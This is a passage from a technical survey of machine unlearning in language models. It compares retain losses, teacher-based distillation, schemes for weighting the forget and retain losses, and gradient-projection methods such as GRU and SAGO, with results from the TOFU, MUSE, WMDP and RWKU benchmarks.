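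When the forget loss is gradient ascent, KL can do worse than cross-entropy as a retain loss, as it did in Ji and colleagues' results on the 10% split of TOFU. This is probably because gradient ascent never weakens during training, so it overpowers KL, the weaker retain loss, sooner. NPO leaves more room for a retain loss that, like KL, takes effect late.

### A teacher that moves

Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, with the model that provides the targets as the teacher and the one in training as the student. A KL retain term is distillation with the original model as a fixed teacher. In the mean-teacher method, which Klochkov adapted from earlier work on image classifiers, the teacher slowly follows the student:

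1. The teacher and the student both start as copies of the original model.
2. The student takes a small step down αL_f + KL(student ‖ teacher), where α is a small weight on the forget loss.
3. The teacher's parameters move a small fraction of the way towards the student's.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The small α keeps the student close to the teacher at all times, but the teacher also moves, so both can gradually end up far from the original model. Near the teacher, the KL term is approximately quadratic, ½(θ − θ′)ᵀH(θ − θ′), where θ′ are the teacher's parameters and H measures how strongly the outputs on retain data change when the parameters move in each direction. Klochkov proves that for small α, the student approximately follows natural gradient descent, which multiplies the forget gradient by the inverse of H. The student therefore moves mostly in directions that barely change its predictions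 on the retain data.

With steps this cautious, the student hardly moved at first under gradient ascent or NPO, because the gradient-ascent gradient on a token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, and this is close to zero on memorised text. Klochkov replaced these losses with −log(1 − p), whose gradient on the logit has size p, so it is largest on memorised tokens and shrinks as they become improbable.

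The table gives his results on the MUSE news articles for that forget loss, with web text as the retain data. The quadratic version replaces the KL term with a function of the differences between student and teacher logits. The fixed-teacher runs used AdamW, and the others used plain gradient descent with momentum.

| Model | Word-for-word recall of forgotten text | Questions on forgotten text | Questions on kept text | MMLU |
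|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 64.2 | 55.2 | 40.0 |
| Retrained | 21.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | – |
| Fixed teacher, KL | 2.9 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 39.6 |
| Moving teacher, KL | 14.8 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 39.0 |
| Moving teacher, quadratic | 8.4 | 40.0 | 50.8 | 31.0 |
| Moving teacher, quadratic, longer run | 8.5 | 24.8 | 51.3 | 19.5 |

With KL, the moving teacher preserved somewhat more than the fixed one, but it also left more word-for-word recall. Neither removed much knowledge of what the articles had reported. The quadratic version appeared to remove that knowledge while keeping knowledge of the other articles intact, but its MMLU score fell below the 25% expected from guessing. Klochkov then fine-tuned a model from this method on instruction data unrelated to the news. Its score on the forgotten articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1, and its MMLU score rose from 33.2 to 40.8. Evidently, the model had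 lost some of its ability to answer questions, but the facts were still in its parameters. Averaging the divergence over web text does little to protect skills, such as question answering, that are rarely needed to predict web text.

### A teacher with instructions

Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, keep the teacher's parameters frozen and control its behavior with a prompt. They prompt it, for instance, to refuse questions about Harry Potter but answer questions about the *Fantastic Beasts* series. The student receives only the question and learns to respond as the teacher did with the prompt. A single loss trains both forgetting and retention, because the prompt determines which one the teacher demonstrates.

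The loss compares raw logits rather than probabilities. It penalises differences between the teacher's and student's logits on the K tokens that the teacher ranks highest, then does the same for the K tokens that the student ranks highest. The student's top tokens matter for forgetting because they include any answer that the student still ranks highly but the teacher no longer does. The penalty, known as Smooth L1, is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones.

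On the Harry Potter benchmark, the score on forgotten questions fell from 32.1 to 2.7, while the score on general questions fell from 84.3 to 78.1. Accuracy on neighbouring topics rose from 57.3% to 58.5%. Attacks that start the model's reply with the first words of a compliant answer succeeded 12.5% of the time, down from 70.5%. The teacher limits what the student can achieve. Given the ideal prompt for each question, the teacher scored 80.1 on general questions, four points below the unprompted model. When the researchers gave the teacher all the prompts at once, its accuracy on neighbouring topics dropped to 26.8%.

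Zhong and colleagues also replaced their loss with one that applies KL to differences between logits. Forgetting became slightly worse, at 3.9, and the attack success rate rose to 23.5%. They conclude that matching relative differences is too weak for unlearning. For retention, though, the KL version did better on general questions (82.3 against 78.1) and only slightly worse on neighbouring topics (56.3% against 57.6% to 58.5% for the alternatives).

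### When the original model is the wrong target

The original model still holds the knowledge that the developer wants to remove, so matching its outputs can preserve some of that knowledge. Suppose a retain prompt is a request for a writer of historical fiction, and the original model assigns three names probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with Carmen Montenegro second. A model retrained without data about her might assign (0.7, 0.02, 0.28). If the current model made this ideal prediction, the KL term from the original to the current model would be 0.58, and its gradient would push Montenegro's logit up with strength 0.28. The retain loss reaches zero only if the current model matches the original again, including the 0.3 probability for Montenegro. Cross-entropy doesn't have this fault, since it pushes Montenegro's logit down if the reference answer is the first name.

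In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) make this objection more generally. They argue that the right target for every prompt is what the retrained model would predict, and that neither a refusal nor the original prediction is a safe substitute. Even on a retain prompt, the model should not always keep its original output distribution, because some of the support for an answer may have come from the forget set.

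Whether the original model is a good target depends on the data. TOFU's invented authors are largely unrelated, and its original and retrained models have the same utility, so the original is probably a good target there. Real knowledge overlaps more. Klochkov reports that on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, the retrained model scored 74.5 on questions about the fan encyclopedia, while the original scored only 66.9. A model that matched the original perfectly would therefore do worse on these questions than a retrained one, although a difference between two fine-tuning runs could have other causes.

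Cong and colleagues propose to correct the original prediction instead of preserving it. For a prompt q and an answer y, they define the contribution of the forget set as

Δ(y, q) = log p₀(y | q) − log p_R(y | q),

where p_R is the retrained model's distribution. In the example, Δ is 2.71 for Montenegro and −0.34 for each of the other names, and subtracting these values from the original log-probabilities gives the retrained prediction exactly. An estimate of Δ need not be perfect. If its error on every answer is at most ε, apart from a constant shared by all answers, each resulting probability is within a factor of e^(2ε) of the right one. An error of 0.1 therefore changes a probability by at most 22%.

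Since p_R is unknown, their method, EASE, estimates Δ with two small assistant models. One learns the forget set and the retain examples most similar to it, and the other learns only those retain examples. At each generation step, EASE subtracts a multiple of the first assistant's logits from the original model's and adds a multiple of the second's. The assistants' shared knowledge, which is close to the target but should be retained, roughly cancels out.

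The most relevant test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 232 prompts, each asking about one author to forget and one to keep. EASE reduced overlap with the forgotten author's answers from 0.374 to 0.245, while overlap with the kept author's answers stayed level, at 0.259 against 0.255. Overlap with the forgotten author's answers was 0.336 under gradient difference and 0.310 under NPO. But it was 0.282 for the retrained model, which Cong and colleagues set as the target, so EASE pushed it below that target. In a separate test on the 5% split of TOFU, EASE's truth ratios were closer to the retrained model's than those of two rival methods. Its divergence was 0.016, against 0.050 for the closer rival, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

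These experiments compare whole methods, so they do not isolate the leak caused by the KL term. Measuring that leak would require keeping the forget loss fixed and changing only the teacher, from the original model to the retrained one, which TOFU makes possible. EASE also leaves the original parameters unchanged and corrects only the output, so it offers no protection once a developer has released the model's weights.

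## Setting the weights between the two losses

With any retain loss, a developer has to set λ in the objective L_f + λL_r. They can choose a fixed value before training, or recompute λ at every step from the sizes of the losses or their gradients.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both losses and better on at least one. If we write each model's losses as (forget loss, retain loss), a model at (2, 3) dominates one at (2, 4), but neither of the models at (2, 3) and (1, 5) dominates the other. A model is Pareto optimal if no other setting of the parameters dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of loss pairs of all such models.

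Pareto optimality is a low bar for unlearning. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* that even a model that has perfectly memorised both the forget set and the retain set is Pareto optimal. The developer wants a model from a particular part of the Pareto front, and the weight is supposed to select that part.

Scalarization combines the two losses into one weighted sum. Bu and colleagues weight the retain loss by c, the retain share, and the forget loss by 1 − c, so λ = c/(1 − c). Retain shares of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 correspond to λ = 9, 1 and 0.11.

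### Three fixed weights on five models

Bu and colleagues tried these three shares on the 10% split of TOFU, training for 15 passes with gradient ascent as the forget loss and cross-entropy as the retain loss. To measure verbatim memorisation, they gave the model the beginning of a text from the forget set and scored the word overlap between its continuation and the original. Their "utility" is the same kind of overlap on questions from the retain set, so it is narrower than TOFU's nine-part score. Each cell below gives memorisation, then utility, both of which were about 1 before unlearning. The last two columns are for methods, explained below, that recompute the weight during training.

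| Model | Share 0.9 | Share 0.5 | Share 0.1 | Loss normalisation | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.805 / 0.992 | 0.027 / 0.308 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.432 / 0.752 | 0.024 / 0.747 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.041 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.305 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.055 / 0.521 | 0.021 / 0.428 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.029 / 0.381 | 0.001 / 0.250 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.022 / 0.376 | 0.046 / 0.792 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.810 / 0.851 | 0.011 / 0.324 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.010 / 0.264 | 0.002 / 0.724 |
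| Mistral-7B | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.945 / 0.944 | 0.410 / 0.517 | 0.259 / 0.925 | 0.009 / 0.996 |

A weighting that works for one model can be useless for another. On Phi-1.5, giving the retention loss a share of 0.9 leaves most of the memorised text in place, equal weights remove the text along with two thirds of the model's utility, and a share of 0.1 destroys the model. On Falcon-1B and GPT2-XL, which are about the same size as Phi-1.5, a share of 0.9 is enough to remove the text. Mistral-7B barely forgets even with equal weights.

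The weight does not transfer between datasets either. Equal weights hardly changed Mistral-7B on TOFU, but on the MUSE news articles they reduced its memorisation, its knowledge of the forgotten articles and its knowledge of the kept ones all to zero. Some of the variation between models may come from the training set-up, because Bu and colleagues updated every parameter of the three small models but only small added matrices (LoRA adapters) in the two larger ones. Results were less sensitive to the weight when they made an image classifier forget pictures of dogs. All three weightings removed the target completely and left accuracy on the other classes between 81.7% and 83.0%.

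### What a fixed weight guarantees

Bu and colleagues restate the standard result that, for any c strictly between 0 and 1, the model that minimises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal. This holds because a model that dominated the minimiser would be no worse on either loss and better on at least one. Since both weights are positive, its weighted sum would be lower than the minimum, which is impossible.

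The proof is sound, but it requires a global minimum, as Bu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In the conference version of the paper, Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025) introduce the result as a property of convex models at convergence. Language models are not convex, and when gradient ascent is used as the forget loss, there may be no minimum to converge to.

For linear models with squared error, *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* proves that gradient difference has a unique minimum once λ passes a threshold. A one-parameter example shows why. Let L_f = −(θ − 1)² and L_r = θ², so that the weighted sum is

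(λ − 1)θ² + 2θ − 1.

For λ ≤ 1 the sum has no lower bound. For λ > 1 its minimum is at θ = −1/(λ − 1), where the retain loss is 100 if λ = 1.1, 1 if λ = 2 and 0.01 if λ = 11. Just above the threshold of λ = 1, a small change in λ greatly changes the retain loss at the minimum. The threshold exists because every large change in θ raises the retain loss, which need not be true of a language model.

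Even where the minimum exists, reaching it may not be worthwhile. In the same paper's simulations, gradient difference with a tuned λ did no better than a fit to the retain sample alone, which matches the paper's theoretical result described earlier. The error bound divides the forget data's contribution by λ, and the best λ is so large that the forget data have little effect.

Bu and colleagues extend their claim to weights that change during training, provided that the weights and the model both converge. They prove that the combined gradient goes to zero but then treat the resulting point as a minimum, which does not follow. A zero gradient establishes only Pareto stationarity. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues, 2026) defines a point as Pareto stationary if some non-negative weights, summing to one, make the weighted gradients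 cancel. Every Pareto-optimal point of a smooth problem has this property, but so do some saddle points. Fine-tuning that stops after a few passes may not reach even a Pareto-stationary point.

A bounded forget loss keeps the weighted sum of the two losses from falling without limit. Khosrowshahli and colleagues use one to train image classifiers to spread their predictions on forgotten images evenly over the C classes. Their loss is a KL divergence that stays between 0 and log C.

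Even with bounded losses, a weighted sum can miss good compromises between forgetting and retention. Suppose three models have (forget, retain) losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). None dominates another. If the forget loss has weight w and the retain loss 1 − w, their weighted sums are 1 − w, w and 0.6. Either w or 1 − w is always at most 0.5, so no weight selects the third model, the only compromise. As w passes 0.5, the best choice jumps from one extreme to the other. If the third model's losses were (0.4, 0.4) instead, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) explains that, in general, weighted sums reach only the convex part of a Pareto front.

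In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) found this failure in a real problem. They trained a very small linear network to predict the torques of three robot arms, using 100,000 random sets of loss weights. The solutions tended to do well on one or two arms and badly on the rest. Two algorithms designed for multiple objectives found balanced solutions that none of these weightings had reached.

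The theory does not show that fixed weights must fail for unlearning too. For a network this narrow, Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums reach the whole front if reversing the signs of some tasks' best predictions can make every pair of tasks non-negatively correlated. This is rarely possible with many tasks, but it is always possible with two, as in unlearning, because reversing one sign turns a negative correlation positive. Their model doesn't cover a loss that rewards error, or a nonlinear network, so the shape of the front in language-model unlearning has to be determined by experiment. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge several experimental studies in which well-tuned fixed weights matched or beat the specialised algorithms.

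Their proposed remedy, choosing between two trained models at random for each input, fills in the gaps in the front but is a poor fit for unlearning. A coin toss between the models at (0, 1) and (1, 0) has expected losses of (0.5, 0.5), lower than the compromise at (0.6, 0.6). But if a developer used this to unlearn Carmen Montenegro, the system would still describe her books half the time.

### Normalised gradient difference

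Suppose the retain gradient has length 0.2 and the forget gradient has length 4. With equal weights, forgetting contributes 20 times as much to the update as retention. Normalised gradient difference (NGDiff), the method of Bu and colleagues, divides each gradient by its own length before adding them:

d = g_r/|g_r| + g_f/|g_f|,

and moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηd. This amounts to recomputing λ = |g_f|/|g_r| at every step, which here is 20. The retain share is (1/0.2) / (1/0.2 + 1/4) = 5/5.25, or about 0.95.

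If φ is the angle between the two gradients, a small NGDiff step lowers the retain loss by about η|g_r|(1 + cos φ) and the forget loss by about η|g_f|(1 + cos φ). Neither quantity can be negative, so to first order the step raises neither loss, and it lowers both unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the two-parameter example from the first section, with g_f = (2, −1) and g_r = (−1, 1), both losses fell only if λ was between 1.5 and 1.67. NGDiff sets λ to √5/√2, or about 1.58. For any two conflicting gradients, NGDiff's λ is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range in which both losses fall.

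Normalising the two gradients gives them equal weight in the parameter update, but the losses can still change at different rates. If the retain gradient has length 0.2 and the forget gradient has length 4, the forget loss still falls 20 times as fast as the retain loss. The guarantee also applies only to the sampled batches and to plain gradient steps, whereas Bu and colleagues trained with Adam.

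*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) found that every type of unlearning-gradient normalisation it tested clearly improved the results, though the differences between types were less clear. The paper recommends computing one gradient length over the whole model, because normalising each module separately may inflate gradients that were small for good reason.

On TOFU, NGDiff beats equal weights on both measured scores with Llama-2-7B, with less memorisation and a utility of 0.724 against 0.324. It does even better with Mistral-7B. With Falcon-1B, a fixed share of 0.9 gives almost the same result as NGDiff. The near-zero memorisation scores are less impressive than they look, because the retrained model in the earlier TOFU comparison still had a ROUGE score of about 40 out of 100 on forgotten authors.

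The MUSE news results are also mixed. With Llama-2-7B, NGDiff cut memorisation from 0.561 to 0.036, while the score on kept articles fell only from 0.646 to 0.556. Equal weights cut memorisation to a similar level, 0.043, but lowered the score on kept articles to 0.275. However, NGDiff removed less knowledge of the forgotten articles. That score fell from 0.755 to 0.455 with NGDiff and to 0.287 with equal weights.

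NGDiff failed with the small models. On kept articles, the score of Phi-1.5 fell from 0.372 to 0.001 and that of Falcon-1B from 0.386 to 0.025, which is inconsistent with Bu and colleagues' claim that the method still performs well on these models. With Phi-1.5, a fixed share of 0.9 dominates NGDiff on all three scores and scores 0.277 on kept articles. One possible reason for the failure is that Phi-1.5 had hardly memorised the news before unlearning, with a score of 0.018. Normalisation gives the forget gradient length 1 however little is left to forget, so the method keeps pushing the model to forget.

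### The automatic learning rate

The normalised direction d has length √(2 + 2 cos φ), which does not shrink when the separate gradients shrink. The learning rate η alone therefore has to control the step size. In the tests on Phi-1.5, a rate of 0.00001 was too low for the model to forget, and 0.0001 halved its ROUGE score on the retain data.

Bu and colleagues choose the rate by fitting a parabola to the retain loss along the direction of the update:

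1. They measure the retain loss at the current parameters, and again after a trial step of size η forwards and one backwards.
2. They fit a parabola through the three values.
3. They use the step size at the parabola's lowest point as the new η, and keep it for ten updates.

Suppose the current retain loss is 0.100, and a trial step of 0.0001 lowers it to 0.098, while the same step backwards raises it to 0.104. The slope is then 0.006/0.0002 = 30 and the curvature is 0.002/0.0001² = 200,000. The best learning rate is the slope divided by the curvature, 0.00015, and any rate below twice that should still lower the retain loss. The forget loss isn't used to choose the rate, because with gradient ascent its ideal step would be infinite. Bu and colleagues report that this method adds 6.6% to the computation.

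The ablation used Phi-1.5 on TOFU. Each cell gives memorisation, then utility.

| Method | Hand-tuned rate | Automatic rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share 0.9 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.20 / 0.42 |
| Fixed share 0.5 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| Loss normalisation | 0.43 / 0.75 | 0.23 / 0.73 |
| NGDiff | 0.02 / 0.61 | 0.01 / 0.75 |

With a hand-tuned learning rate, normalising the gradients doubles utility compared with equal weights, at about the same memorisation. The automatic learning rate adds another 0.14 to utility, so most of the gain comes from normalisation. The automatic rate helps retention only when combined with NGDiff. With a fixed weight, it increases forgetting but lowers utility, perhaps because the combined direction can raise the retain loss, in which case no positive step size is good.

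### Normalising losses, or gradients at the logits

An alternative that takes less compute is to divide each loss by its own current value, treating the divisor as a constant when computing gradients. For gradient difference, this sets λ to the cross-entropy on the forget set divided by the cross-entropy on the retain set. If the two cross-entropies start at 0.105 and 0.051, λ is about 2. Once the forget tokens have a probability of 0.01, their cross-entropy is 4.6 and λ is about 90 if the retain loss is unchanged. But before weighting, the gradient on a forget token's logit is then only about 20 times as large as that on a retain token's.

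The resulting update is the same as gradient descent on log CE(retain set) − log CE(forget set). The logarithm gives further forgetting diminishing returns, which improves on plain gradient ascent, but the retain term now has no lower bound. Cutting the retain cross-entropy from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the objective as much as raising the forget cross-entropy from 1 to 10, so the method encourages overfitting to the retain data. This may be why Phi-1.5 still had a memorisation score of 0.432 after unlearning. The method had the opposite problem on Llama-2-7B, where utility fell to 0.264, so the size of a loss seems to predict the strength of its gradient unreliably.

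JensUn++, the 2026 method of Peleg and colleagues from the previous section, compares gradients but takes them with respect to the logits rather than the parameters. It multiplies the forget loss by

α = |g_r| / (|g_f| + ε), with ε = 0.00001,

where both gradients are now logit gradients, and minimises λ_f αL_f + λ_r L_r. With lengths of 0.2 and 4, α is 0.05. NGDiff brings both gradients to length 1, whereas JensUn++ shrinks or stretches the forget gradient to the length of the retain gradient. The developer still sets λ_f and λ_r, which were 0.33 and 1 in the main runs on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

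Equalizing the two losses' gradients at the logits adds negligible computation, because backpropagation starts there and produces these gradients before the compute-heavy pass through the network. NGDiff has to backpropagate each loss separately and keep the two parameter gradients apart until it knows both lengths. However, gradients that are equal at the logits can become unequal as they pass back through the layers.

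JensUn++ turns off rescaling whenever either loss is below 0.00001. Without this rule, training could not start, because the retain loss is zero at the first update, so α would be zero and neither term would change the parameters. Near the end of training, a vanishing forget gradient would instead make α very large.

Peleg and colleagues call the rescaling essential, and their ablation partly supports this. Without it, the model did not forget the Challenger disaster at the usual learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Raising the learning rate to 4 × 10⁻⁵ and λ_f to 0.5 gave nearly the same immediate benefit as rescaling. The model forgot every target fact and scored 49.8% on the retain questions, against 50.5% with rescaling. The difference was larger after the researchers trained the models further to test whether the facts would return, with 44% coming back without rescaling and 16% with it.

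All these schemes take equal influence as the default, which is open to question. Xiao and colleagues argue that retention is the primary goal and that forgetting should proceed only where it does no harm, so they change the update itself, as the next section describes. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) argues that a fixed weight can't respond when retention becomes harder partway through training, and raises the weight whenever the retain loss exceeds a limit. The section on constraints covers this approach. A single weight also can't account for differences between examples in the forget set. *BalDRO* (2026) notes that gradient ascent has no stopping rule for individual examples, so it ends up over-forgetting some and under-forgetting others.

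### Learning rate and stopping time as hidden weights

The original model has a low retain loss, and unlearning mostly raises it. Anything that keeps the parameters near their original values θ0 therefore protects retention, even if it isn't part of the objective. For example, NGDiff with plain gradient steps and a constant learning rate η moves the parameters by at most 2η per update, so after T updates they are at most 2ηT from θ0. Halving either η or T halves this limit.

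Peleg and colleagues' tuning runs for gradient difference show the effect. The researchers used the same Llama model, with the Challenger disaster as the topic to unlearn, and counted a target fact as known if the model gave it in response to any phrasing of the question.

| Learning rate | λ | Target facts still known | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100% | 51.1% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 40% | 45.8% |
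| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 8% | 43.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 0% | 41.4% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 68% | 46.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 4% | 45.2% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 60% | 47.4% |

Starting from the run at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ with λ = 1, lowering the rate to 3 × 10⁻⁷ has much the same effect as raising λ to 5. But the two settings are not fully interchangeable. The run with λ = 2 at 5 × 10⁻⁷ dominates the run with λ = 1 at 4 × 10⁻⁷, so adjusting only one setting can miss a better result. The run with λ = 0.5 shows less forgetting, although a lower retain weight should produce more. With one result per setting, it is hard to tell whether this is noise.

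A small change in the learning rate can also change the result sharply. In an arithmetic test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, gradient difference at a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶ lowered accuracy on the forget task only from 87% to 83%. At 8 × 10⁻⁶, forget accuracy fell to 1.5% and retain accuracy went from 91% to 82%. Retain accuracy was 18% at 2 × 10⁻⁵ but 80% at 3 × 10⁻⁵, where forget accuracy was 28%. A sweep over λ at any one of these rates could therefore give a misleading picture of the weight's effect.

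How much the weight λ matters depends on the forget loss. With NPO on the Challenger topic, increasing λ from 0.5 to 5 raised the retain score from 17.8% to 40.9% and left the share of known facts at 20%. With JensUn, which does not rescale its bounded losses, the retain score on the same model stayed between 48.8% and 49.8% as λ went from 0.25 to 2. But on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, doubling JensUn's λ from 1 to 2 raised the share of target facts still known from 0% to 88%, while the retain score fell from 50.2% to 46.6%. Even with bounded losses, a weight tuned on one model may need retuning for another.

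Stopping time has received less systematic study, but it also affects the balance between forgetting and retention. In Klochkov's moving-teacher experiments, the model trained for longer forgot more of the news but also lost more MMLU accuracy. Two studies that report the same λ but train for different numbers of passes therefore give retention different weights.

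## Changing the update when the gradients conflict

Suppose the forget gradient is g_f = (−3, 4) and the retain gradient is g_r = (2, 1). Their inner product is −2, so a small forgetting step raises the retain loss. No retain weight can remove this conflict, because multiplying g_r by a positive number leaves the angle between the gradients at about 100 degrees. The weight only determines how much progress the update sacrifices on each loss.

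As in the first section's example, an update can still lower both losses, here if the weight λ is between 0.4 and 12.5. But if the forget gradient becomes ten times as long, the range moves to between 4 and 125, and an update with λ fixed at 1 raises the retain loss. Normalising the gradients keeps the weight within the range as it moves. The methods in this section instead change the update according to how the two gradients are aligned, and some do so separately for different parts of the model.

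### Projecting the forget gradient

In GRU, short for gradient rectified unlearning, Wang and colleagues replace the forget gradient with the closest vector g that does not raise the retain loss to first order:

minimise |g − g_f|² subject to g · g_r ≥ 0.

If g_f already meets the condition, the answer is g_f itself. If not, the solution takes three steps.

1. Introduce a multiplier κ ≥ 0 for the constraint and minimise ½|g − g_f|² − κ(g · g_r).
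2. Set the slope with respect to g to zero, which gives g = g_f + κg_r.
3. Choose the smallest κ that meets the constraint, since the change to the gradient has length κ|g_r|. This is κ = −(g_f · g_r)/|g_r|².

In the example, κ = 2/5 = 0.4 and g = (−2.2, 4.4). This vector is perpendicular to g_r, so a small step along it leaves the retain loss almost unchanged. The forget loss still falls by about 24.2η, nearly as much as the 25η from the raw forget gradient.

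Projection shortens the gradient to sin φ times its original length, where φ is the angle between g_f and g_r. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projected gradient is zero and the model stops changing. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing a new forget batch when that happens.

The correction κg_r is a retain gradient with a weight that adapts to each pair of batches, so whenever the gradients conflict, GRU also takes a small training step on the retain data. Wang and colleagues, however, say they use retain gradients only as constraints, and they expect this to reduce overfitting to the retain set.

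### GRU on the benchmarks

Retain batches are small, so their gradients are noisy. GRU therefore projects against a moving average,

ḡ_r ← (1 − γ)ḡ_r + γg_r,

where g_r comes from the latest batch. With γ = 0.05, the average draws mainly on the last 20 or so batches, while with γ = 0.99 it is almost the same as the latest gradient. A small γ reduces noise, but the older gradients belong to parameters that the model no longer has.

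The averaging seems to matter little. Wang and colleagues chose γ = 0.99 for WMDP and 0.8 for MUSE, which average very little. In their sweep with NPO on the 5% split of TOFU, the run without averaging kept the most utility, 0.57, and its forgetting was close to the best of the averaged runs. GRU also caps the length of the projected gradient, but the cap doesn't explain the gains. With gradient ascent on the same split, a cap alone left model utility at zero, while GRU raised it to 0.51.

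The table gives results without and with GRU for four losses. "NPO + retain" adds cross-entropy on the retain set to NPO. The TOFU columns are for the 10% split with Llama-2-7B, and the WMDP columns are for Zephyr. Forget quality is a logarithm, apparently to base e, so the 0.05 threshold is at −3.0.

| Loss | TOFU forget quality | TOFU utility | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU | MUSE, kept text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
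| Original model | −48.6 | 0.63 | 63.7 | 58.1 | 69.4 |
| Gradient ascent | −14.4 → −12.2 | 0.00 → 0.31 | 24.7 → 24.7 | 24.7 → 28.5 | 0.0 → 6.7 |
| Gradient difference | −13.9 → −11.8 | 0.39 → 0.54 | 24.7 → 24.7 | 25.9 → 30.0 | 8.7 → 9.9 |
| NPO | −8.7 → −2.5 | 0.29 → 0.46 | 26.6 → 25.6 | 30.3 → 37.0 | 0.0 → 9.6 |
| NPO + retain | −12.6 → −2.9 | 0.48 → 0.50 | 27.1 → 26.4 | 47.2 → 50.3 | 23.6 → 30.7 |

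GRU improves nearly every entry and worsens none, but few of the models both forget what they should and keep most of their other abilities. On TOFU, the two NPO runs pass the forget-quality threshold while keeping most of their utility. On WMDP, three of the four models remain more than 20 points below the original model on MMLU. On MUSE, all of the models lose more than half of their knowledge of the kept text. They also score zero on questions about the forgotten text, with or without GRU, whereas the retrained model scores 30.1, so projection did not prevent over-forgetting.

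Comparing methods is hard when both forgetting and retention change, so Wang and colleagues also compared models at equal utility. They mixed each unlearned model's parameters with those of the original until utility reached a set fraction of its starting value. The original Phi-1.5 model had a forget quality of −28.8 on the 5% split. At 85% of the original utility, adding GRU improved forget quality from −22.0 to −8.6 with gradient ascent and from −15.7 to −9.5 with NPO. At 95%, it improved forget quality from −28.1 to −18.8 with gradient ascent and from −25.0 to −14.0 with NPO. This is the best evidence that GRU improves the trade-off instead of just moving along it, although none of these models come close to −3.0.

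### Projection by module and the sign rule

GRU treats all the model's parameters as one vector. A conflict in one layer can then change the update in layers where the gradients agree, and agreement in some layers can hide a conflict in another. Xiao and colleagues therefore project separately within each module, such as a single weight matrix. They adapt PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for training one model on several tasks. When two tasks conflict, PCGrad projects both gradients, but Xiao and colleagues project only the forget gradient because they regard retention as the main task. They then add the retain gradient, so in the example the update becomes (−2.2, 4.4) + (2, 1) = (−0.2, 5.4).

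For each parameter, their own method, SAGO (sign-align gradient optimization), uses the retain gradient if the two gradients have opposite signs and the forget gradient if they have the same sign. In the example, the signs differ on the first parameter (−3 and 2) and match on the second (4 and 1), so the update is (2, 4). Xiao and colleagues reason that a parameter with opposing gradients probably carries general knowledge, and that one with matching signs is safe to use for forgetting.

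The table compares the possible updates. The last two columns give each update's inner products with g_r and g_f. A small step of size η lowers each loss by about η times the corresponding inner product.

| Update | Vector | Cosine with g_r | Fall in retain loss | Fall in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gradient alone | (−3, 4) | −0.18 | −2 | 25 |
| GRU projection | (−2.2, 4.4) | 0 | 0 | 24.2 |
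| Plain sum | (−1, 5) | 0.26 | 3 | 23 |
| Projection plus g_r | (−0.2, 5.4) | 0.41 | 5 | 22.2 |
| SAGO | (2, 4) | 0.80 | 8 | 10 |

Updates that better protect retention also forget less. SAGO lowers the retain loss the most but achieves less than half as much forgetting as the plain sum. It can even undo forgetting. For example, if the retain gradient were (6, 1), the SAGO update would be (6, 4). Its inner product with g_f is −2, so the forget loss would rise, whereas the plain sum, (3, 5), would still lower it.

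SAGO is close to projection that treats each parameter as its own module. Such a projection would delete the −3 and keep the 4, and adding the retain gradient g_r would then give (2, 5). SAGO adds g_r only where the signs of the two gradients differ, which gives (2, 4).

Cosines measured during training show the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues averaged them over 100 steps on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The cosine between the update and the retain gradient was 0.42 for gradient difference, 0.52 with projection and 0.57 with SAGO. The cosine between the update and the forget gradient was 0.50, 0.29 and 0.17, respectively.

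### What SAGO preserves

Xiao and colleagues tested the weighted sum, projection by module and SAGO with three forget losses. The third, SimNPO, is a variant of NPO that uses the average log-probability per token and doesn't compare the model with the original. On RWKU, they removed knowledge of 50 famous people at once from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with Wikipedia passages about 50 other people as the retain set. Each cell gives the score on the material to forget, then the retention score, which is measured on MMLU for WMDP and on neighbouring knowledge for RWKU.

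| Test | Forget loss | Weighted sum | Projection | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity (original 64.4 / 59.8) | Gradient ascent | 24.7 / 25.1 | 24.5 / 53.0 | 26.0 / 54.1 |
| | NPO | 30.5 / 38.2 | 32.9 / 55.4 | 30.0 / 56.0 |
| | SimNPO | 26.1 / 26.7 | 28.7 / 56.4 | 28.2 / 57.4 |
| RWKU (original 83.2 / 85.1) | Gradient ascent | 10.7 / 15.5 | 2.3 / 18.8 | 3.9 / 32.1 |
| | NPO | 8.9 / 13.1 | 3.0 / 28.4 | 5.4 / 41.7 |
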